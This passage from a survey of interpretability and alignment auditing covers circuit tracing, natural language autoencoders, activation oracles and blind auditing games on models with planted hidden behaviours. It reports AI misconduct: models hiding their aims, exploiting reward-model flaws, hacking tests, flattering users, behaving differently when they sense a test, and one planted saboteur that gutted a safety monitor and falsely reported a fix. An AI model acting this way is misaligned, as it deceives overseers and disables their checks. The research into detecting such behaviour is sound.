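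The graphs predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well over short distances. The influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the corrected copy and in the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be the same direction), but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The tests in the case studies were fairly lenient, because Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layers where the effect was largest. But they fixed the labels and groups before they measured any effects.

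Because the attention shares were copied from the original model, the graph could not explain how the model computed them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature for the letter that goes with the correct option. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention. This gap has narrowed since March 2025. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a method that explains attention shares in terms of features.

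Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method, in work presented on Neuronpedia. A free program on PyPI, *circuit-tracer*, lets anyone build graphs for models that have trained transcoders and test them by changing feature values. For auditors, the main caution in the original work still seems right. A graph that reveals a hidden aim is worth following up, but one that shows nothing suspicious is only slight evidence that the model is safe, since the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

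### Back to neurons

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders because single neurons seemed too hard to use. Arora and colleagues found in 2026 that this was partly a result of how earlier studies had compared neurons with these methods. Those studies used the output of the MLP, where the neurons' values are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own values, one step earlier, and a better way to estimate each neuron's influence from gradients.

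They tested both on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher score than "is", and the difference between the two scores is the measure m. A circuit is a small set of components that is supposed to account for this difference. To test one, the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average value over many texts and calculate

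circuit faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything averaged) / (m in the full model − m with everything averaged)

If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness score is 0.9. "Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than it does for explanations. When the circuit is averaged and the rest is left intact, a good circuit should score close to 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task without it. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests, making them about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Circuits built from MLP outputs had to be about 100 times larger than those built from neurons, even before the change in the gradient method.

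Neurons are part of the model itself, so a neuron circuit has no reconstruction error and doesn't require the compute to train a second network. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example on Llama and found small sets of neurons that represented the intermediate step from city to state. Steering these neurons changed the answer. The same two-step mechanism thus appeared in another company's model when studied with a different method. But a small circuit may still be hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoder features much easier to interpret than neurons, as rated by language models, while Arora and colleagues measured the circuits' size and effect on the output.

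A circuit found on some examples may also explain little about how the model handles others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP blocks, with circuits made of neurons. The large components recurred across examples of a task, but largely the same ones appeared in circuits for unrelated tasks. The neurons varied both between tasks and between examples of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason why a circuit may not generalize, as a model may handle examples of the same task in different ways. Circuits from different versions of one task could overlap little and work poorly on each other's examples. There may therefore be no single circuit for addition, and a graph for 36 + 59 needs new tests before anyone applies it to other sums.

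### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if a circuit passes all these tests, another circuit with a different explanation may pass them equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense.

The study used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can calculate this in at least two ways. It can check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first condition holds. Or it can check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either condition holds.

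| Inputs | At least one, both | Only the first, only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Looking inside a network does not always show which algorithm it uses, even when the candidate algorithms produce different intermediate results. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for a network that computes XOR. They ran the network on one pair of inputs, inserted activations from a run on another pair, and checked whether the output matched what each algorithm would give after the same swap. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places in the network. Many different parts of the network could also compute XOR without the rest, and each of those parts fitted more than one interpretation of its neurons.

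Interventions can narrow the choice between explanations, though not always to one, because an explanation has to predict what happens when someone changes the network as well as what it normally outputs. In the capital questions described above, zeroing the twelve neurons fitted the idea that they held the name of the capital, but swapping in values from other questions counted heavily against it. In the XOR network, the rival algorithms still fitted the results after swaps. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for explanations that let them predict or control the network, in which case two rivals that do this equally well are both acceptable. An auditor who wants to know whether a forecast came from reasoning or from memory still has to choose between them, because the two would call for different levels of trust.

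Yavuz looked for the same problem in ordinary language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz started from a Goodfire demonstration in which Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random ones did not. Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three smaller models and copied the values of twelve selected neurons from a run on the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did.

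Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test all of them. The full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer. Most of the data fit a simpler account than two rival explanations. The neurons' effects came close to adding up, apart from a general shrinkage in larger groups. If the right answer leads by 4.5 and each of twelve neurons lowers that lead by 1, any five will reverse it, and twelve neurons contain two separate groups of five. Such pairs were also more common where the model's lead was small, as this account would predict, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. On this reading, it would be a mistake to single out one such group as the cause.

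In a further control, copying values into the twelve neurons from an unrelated two-step question also cut the lead, by a median of 85 to 92 percent depending on the model, so much of the effect may come from disturbing the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba". Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate step. The same neurons had much weaker effects on other questions than on rephrasings of the original one.

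## Translating activations into sentences

Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits give researchers directions or neurons that they still have to name. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that produces English sentences instead. One language model puts an activation into words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the words alone.

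### Describing and rebuilding

Both models start as copies of the model under study. Suppose the model under study has processed "Prices rose again in March, and the central bank", and a researcher records the activation at the last word. The first copy, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt to write a description, with the activation inserted where the numbers for one token would normally go. It is not given the original text. It writes four or five short passages, perhaps including "news report on inflation, a decision on interest rates probably follows". Because it samples its words, a second run gives a different description.

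The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation. The researchers scale activations to length 1 and measure the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version. If the original is (0.6, 0.8) and the rebuilt version is (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Over many activations they report the fraction of variance explained:

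FVE = 1 − average error of the rebuilt activations / average error of always guessing the mean activation

If those two averages are 0.08 and 0.4, the FVE is 0.8.

The reconstructor is trained with regression and the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, which makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors. For example, if "news report on inflation" leads to an error of 0.08 and "football report" to an error of 0.5, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the first.

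### What the training does not reward

This procedure does not check whether a description is true. Anthropic's introduction to the method explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the procedure uses accurate reconstruction as a proxy for accurate description. It also does not reward readable text, because the reconstructor could learn to use a private code as well as English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

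To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to the style of the summaries. But Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the text alone and was told to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating plausible guesses about a model's thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

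In tests, the descriptions showed little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Even so, a false description can help the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence may contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. In the example above, "the text quotes the head of the central bank" would point the reconstructor towards monetary policy, although the text quotes nobody. The Anthropic team's measurements fit this argument. On average, deleting a false claim related to the topic worsened the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one.

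### Results on three Claude models

The researchers trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each reading a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They used five tests in which they knew some of what an activation should contain. Scores on all five rose during training, though sometimes only a little, as when the score for Opus 4.6 on a classification test rose from 83 to 86 percent. The Opus autoencoder rebuilt activations less accurately than the other two but scored best on four of the five tests, so the FVE is a poor guide for comparing autoencoders of different models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that a model given the whole prompt would probably do well on all five tests. The results therefore do not show that an auditor learns more from the descriptions than from reading the prompt.

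Invented details remained common. The share of false claims about the prompt stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing fell. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and give little weight to single statements. Repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring activations come from almost the same text and can lead to the same mistake. The researchers also derived these rules from claims they could check against the prompt, and the rules may not hold for claims about a model's reasoning.

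### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers examined five such conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned others.

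This led the team to suspect faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the best evidence in the audit, because the descriptions led to a prediction about something outside the model that could easily have been wrong. The team would have had to retrain the model without these examples to show that they caused the switching.

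In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". The descriptions also contained references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive, but the attribution graph doesn't test this conclusion.

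The team also tested descriptions by editing them. They rebuilt one activation from the original description and another from the edited version, then added the difference to the model's own activation, a form of steering. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that it would normally have ended with "rabbit". Changing "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

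In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit did not contain the new answer. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the added direction may work like a new instruction. If so, the result shows that something in the activation affects the choice, but not that it is a belief. The model's behaviour was also brittle, and apparently did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

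### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Auditors can catch this if the model mentions the test in its reasoning. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and did not mention a test in its reasoning. But one description of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

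To measure how often this happened, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade their descriptions. They flagged a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those evaluations the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, they flagged two of 50 coding sessions from ordinary use, both of which were about designing evaluations.

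Rates only slightly above 5 percent mean little, because the method gives each transcript 50 chances of a false alarm. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5 percent of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Two flags in 50 sessions are also compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 to 14 percent. The method can also miss cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a check of the written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom included the short passage where the model mentioned the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

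They supported the measure with two further experiments. Steering the model towards a direction associated with testing raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but argue that it could represent an artificial prompt or an exam format instead of a belief about being tested. The steering experiment can't rule this out, because its direction came from prompts stating that the model was undergoing testing. Researchers could separate the explanations by collecting artificial-looking prompts from ordinary use, such as exam questions pasted in by students, and checking whether the descriptions still mentioned a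 test.

### An automated audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a planted behaviour. It had been trained to exploit known errors in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. For example, Haiku added chocolate to recipes because the reward model supposedly preferred that. It had learned about these errors from made-up documents describing a supposed Oxford study. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to work out why Haiku behaved this way.

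Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause of the model's odd habits without access to the training data, which the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't help. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The descriptions did not help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. They also didn't help when agents could search the collection containing the made-up documents, since a simple search was enough.

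The choice of layer mattered, as an autoencoder trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought earlier rules had undervalued.

The success is also hard to interpret because the verbalizer started as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study. When it received an activation from a recipe with chocolate, it could have produced the explanation from those weights rather than from the activation. In that case, an auditor would still have discovered something the planted model had learned, but not necessarily something that was active when that model wrote the recipe.

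### Cost and longer training

Training and use both take a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens. The researchers regard that transcript length as roughly the practical limit, so auditors have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

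Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the computation needed by averaging activations over a stretch of text. Averaging helped detect passages where Qwen3-8B had invented a fact, because the signs were spread over the whole passage. But it made it harder to find a secret word the model was hiding, because the descriptions mentioned the word mainly at the start of the reply.

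They also rewarded the verbalizer for claims that another model could verify. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague. With ordinary training, all their test scores rose over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved mathematics problems and which period a book came from, even though the autoencoder kept getting better at rebuilding activations. An auditor therefore can't assume that the autoencoder with the highest FVE gives the most useful descriptions.

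### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "Does the model believe it is being tested?" It needs much less computation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports 10 processor-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B, with about a million training examples. An oracle also lets an auditor ask about one property directly, instead of relying on a description to mention it.

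But the question put to an oracle can suggest the answer. If an auditor asks why a model treated a user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible reason from the question alone. A verbalizer gets no such cue, so a mention of Russian in its description is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10 percent in either direction. The order of the options may matter too, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) presents "evaluation" and "deployment" to its oracle in both orders and averages the results.

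An oracle can also answer correctly without revealing anything about how the model works. It may reconstruct the prompt from the activation and answer from that, a problem *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. Verbalizers can do the same. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on one common group of tests, a model that read only the input text did at least as well as methods that read activations. To learn what a description adds, an auditor therefore has to compare it with what a capable reader could infer from the text.

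Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, either from the text or from descriptions of its own activations. It did better with the descriptions for almost every one of 32 wordings of the question, so the descriptions brought out information that the model had but could not report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model would not have needed the descriptions to answer these questions.

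### J-space

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which starts from the idea that people can put into words, and deliberately reason with, only a small fraction of what their brains process. The corresponding part of a language model is what they call its J-space. They find it with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to produce. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, give the formula:

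J = average of Σ ∂(last-layer activation at position t′) / ∂(activation at position t)

The sum runs over position t and all later positions t′, and the average is over many ordinary texts. J measures how a small change in one layer's activation typically changes the last layer's. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by J and applies the model's usual final step, which gives a score for every token. For example, if the multiplication gave (1.0, 0.5), the toy weights from the first section would give "fall" the highest score, 2.5 (ignoring a rescaling step).

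This method gives the auditor single words rather than sentences written by a second language model, which leaves less room for made-up explanations. But the auditor still has to interpret the words, and an average over many texts may describe a particular prompt badly.

In its post on this work, Anthropic reports that J-space affects how well Claude performs certain reasoning tasks. For instance, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". Anthropic also reports that recalling simple facts does not depend on J-space. A model that "forecasts" an inflation rate by remembering the published figure might therefore leave no trace of that recall in J-space.

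Wang and colleagues used the lens to detect unfaithful reasoning. They took pairs of reasoning texts on the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful, and looked for words whose directions separated the two at different layers and stages of the reasoning. A classifier then used these words to label new texts as faithful or unfaithful. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, was 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best other methods scored 0.655 and 0.644. The advantage varied between datasets. On BonaFide, the detector scored 0.852 for Qwen3, and an ordinary probe scored 0.819.

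The detector is not accurate enough to judge single answers. If one reasoning text in ten is unfaithful and the detector is right 75 percent of the time on both faithful and unfaithful texts, three out of four flags will be false alarms. Like a probe, the detector may also be picking up something that only correlates with the labels.

### When a fluent description misleads

A verbalizer's text has to help rebuild a particular activation, a constraint that a model explaining itself does not face. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how much this constraint achieves, using the reconstructor of one published autoencoder to measure which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The activation's own description fitted better than one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons, but it fitted better than a copy with one claim made false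 only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

The test relied on the original descriptions being true, but they often contain some false details. It also covered only claims about the conversation. Still, human readers can't compare a description with the real activation, as the reconstructor could, so they will probably find false claims at least as hard to spot by inspection.

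In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help predict what a model will do. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was given a short program that generates random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers because of the names of the program's inputs, "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from the transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. They then let it also use a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

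None of the three tools improved the predictions for Gemma or Qwen3-8B, and the result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases. This negative result is somewhat more credible because Ong and two of the other researchers had also worked on natural language autoencoders. It does not contradict the automated audit, where the agents had to discover a planted aim rather than predict the effect of an edit.

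Bazzani and Mossing ran into the same limit when they used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements raised the score after the first 100 steps. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, in which case better descriptions won't solve the problem.

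A description is therefore most useful for suggesting a cause to test, as in the search for faulty training data. Suppose an economist asks a model to forecast inflation for a past year, and the description of an activation includes "recalls the published figure". She can reject the description if it misstates the prompt, but she can't confirm from the prompt that the model used its memory. To test this, she could rewrite the economic history in the prompt so that it implies a much higher rate. If the model still gives the published figure, the description was probably right.

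## Blind trials on models with planted behaviours

A tool meant to find problems that nobody suspects is harder to judge than a test for a specific problem, such as whether an economic forecast came from memory. If an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. Nobody can say how often such audits fail, because there is no list of the model's true faults.

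In an auditing game, researchers get round this by creating the fault themselves. They train a hidden behaviour into a model and usually train the model not to admit it. Investigators who don't know what the behaviour is then examine the model with a fixed set of tools, and the organisers compare their findings with what they planted. Suppose the planted behaviour is to lower inflation forecasts whenever a prompt mentions an election. If 6 of 20 auditors find it by chatting with the model, and 12 of another 20 find it when they can also read activations, the white-box tools have an uplift of 30 percentage points. With so few auditors, the standard error of the uplift is

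√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.15

or 15 points, so the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 60 points.

### Games with human auditors

Later games build on one that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models and then to conceal this aim, which is much the same as that of the planted version of Haiku 3.5 in the previous section. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes finding it by inspecting the active features of a sparse autoencoder. Marks and colleagues also introduced a black-box technique called user sampling, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The model may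 reveal there what it has learned to hide when answering as the assistant.

The result showed that auditors can find a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they will. Even if the teams were comparable, three successes in four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. A team also can't play again once it knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed.

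Anthropic ran a blind trial of its own pre-release audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work. One of them, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the lists of suspicious phrases the monitor searched for and reported that it had fixed the problem. The researchers added two benign models and ran Petri, a program in which one language model holds test conversations with another. Bowman then had two hours to decide from the results which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve once in 32 tries.

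Petri's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts of the other two, but this was obscured by summaries of thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made the game easier.

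Without benign models, an auditor who always reported sabotage would get a perfect score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a contest involving models that deliberately underperform on tests, also included benign models. In the final round, the benign models had odd but harmless habits meant to distract the auditors.

### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in February 2026 to compare auditing tools on many models with planted behaviours instead of a single model. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the role of a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some copies flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some invent citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

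To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained one group of models on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained another group on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had supposedly shown it. In a summary from March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the models confessed to the behaviour on about 9 percent of test prompts after transcript training and 51 percent after document training.

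To train the models to conceal their behaviours, the researchers used an automated attacker to draw out confessions and another language model to rewrite the replies without them. Half the models learned only to imitate the rewritten replies. The other half also learned to avoid the original confessions, through Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses both good and bad examples. After KTO, the confession rates were about 1 and 2 percent. Each of the 14 behaviours was planted in two ways and concealed in two ways, which gave 56 models.

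The training also unintentionally taught many KTO models to add an invented user message to the end of their replies, because an average of 11.2 percent of the training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's should have been. An auditor who reported this fault would have been right but would have received no credit. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments.

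The auditor in AuditBench is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if another language model judges that at least one of the guesses describes the planted behaviour. Each tool is tested in 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs in total. This scoring is generous because a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report a behaviour in a model that has none.

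### Success rates by tool and training method

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one more tool. The table gives the average success rate over all 56 models.

| Additional tool | What the agent gets | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Continuations of many texts, without the chat format | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | User messages written by the model in many contexts | 53.2 |
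| Scaffolded prefilling | Many replies whose opening words the tool has fixed | 51.6 |
| None | Chat only | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | The same kinds of output, one input at a time | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Petri | Summaries and transcripts of 50 test conversations | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | Replies with and without an "honesty" direction added to the activations | 22.3 |

"Scaffolded" means a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the tool runs them at once. Scaffolding raised success by 17 to 23 points, although the agent could have written the inputs itself.

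Scaffolded user sampling helped most clearly with contextual optimism, a behaviour where the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. An auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic will not see this. When the model had to write user messages, it invented users who worked there, and the agent then compared how the model treated different people. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a transcript-trained one, while none of the white-box tools helped.

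The lead of scaffolded text completion came almost entirely from document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on those that had learned to imitate rewritten replies and 82.6 percent on those trained with KTO. Since the four groups are the same size, its average on the transcript-trained models must have been

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 ≈ 31 percent

This is probably because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4's hidden behaviour tends to write similar documents when it continues plain text. Having the model continue plain text is a good way to find the planted behaviour, but it depends on the training data having included such documents.

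The five white-box tools also did best on the easiest models. The next table compares their average with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | How it was concealed | Change with white-box tools (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 |

Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the strongest of the five. Sparse autoencoders added little overall but helped in one case where the agent had no idea what to look for. In that case, a document-trained model argued against AI regulation when a user brought up specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 8 of 16 with a list of active features, several of which concerned AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with scaffolded text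 completion, which needs no access to the model's internals.

On transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Testing the tools only on document-trained models would have led an auditor to greatly overestimate how well they work on these models.

### Evidence that the agents did not use

An additional tool can make an agent worse. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, checking whether their outputs contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

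Part of the gap came from agents not using the tools they had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Other tools distracted the agent. Honesty steering often made models claim faults they did not have, and the agent used its limited budget to follow these up. With Petri, the agent tested the model about a third as often as it did without it. It noticed more often that a model deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs instead of 17), but it noticed a strong concern for animal welfare less often (37 instead of 60).

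Sometimes the agent had the right evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion. One planted model wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery. Recognising that a clue fits a known behaviour is easier than inferring the behaviour from the clue, so a tool can look better when its evaluator already knows the answer. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might make fewer of these mistakes.

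The rankings also depend on how well each tool is built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new version of honesty steering, the worst tool in the first table, that applies the direction differently and uses new examples to find it. On document-trained models, the new version succeeded in about 83 to 91 percent of runs, compared with 35 to 39 percent for the original, which makes it about as good as scaffolded text completion on the same kind of model. The developers tested their own tool and did not try it on the harder transcript-trained models, but the result suggests that the table does not settle how well white-box methods can work.

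*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains additional weights that make a model report behaviours it has learned. The agent succeeded in 59 percent of runs with this tool, compared with 53 percent with the next best tool. This lead may no longer exist, since the current version of AuditBench reports 58.0 percent for scaffolded text completion.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The main objection to auditing games is that planted behaviours may be unlike the ones auditors will meet in practice. If a model's forecasts are too optimistic because it learned from years of ordinary financial news, text completion cannot recover a set of 40,000 documents describing that bias, because no such set exists. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that narrow training may make their models easier to audit, because it changes a small and readable part of the model's representations. Planted behaviours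 could also be harder to find than natural ones, since nobody is likely to have trained the optimistic model to conceal its bias.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military, in two models with about a billion parameters each. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each behaviour appeared about equally often with every method. A language model that hadn't been told the behaviour then tried to identify it from an activation oracle's answers.

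| How the model acquired the behaviour | Average accuracy with activation oracles (percent) |
|---|---|
| All seven methods of direct training | 41.1 |
| Direct training, with the behaviour worked into the model's normal preference data | 10.8 |
| Imitating the replies of a directly trained model | 16.3 |

Before release, developers commonly train models on preference data, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers. Planting the behaviour through this data is closer to how a natural fault might arise, and it made the behaviour much harder to identify. The behaviour was also about 2.5 times harder to identify in models that only imitated another model's replies than in directly trained ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training may leave traces because the training texts are written in an unnatural style, which models trained by imitation don't pick up.

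No simple rule predicted which models would be hard to audit. Mixing unrelated text into the training data lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods changed between behaviours and between the two base models. The tools generally worked better when they could compare a planted model with the original, but an auditor of a commercial model often doesn't have the original.

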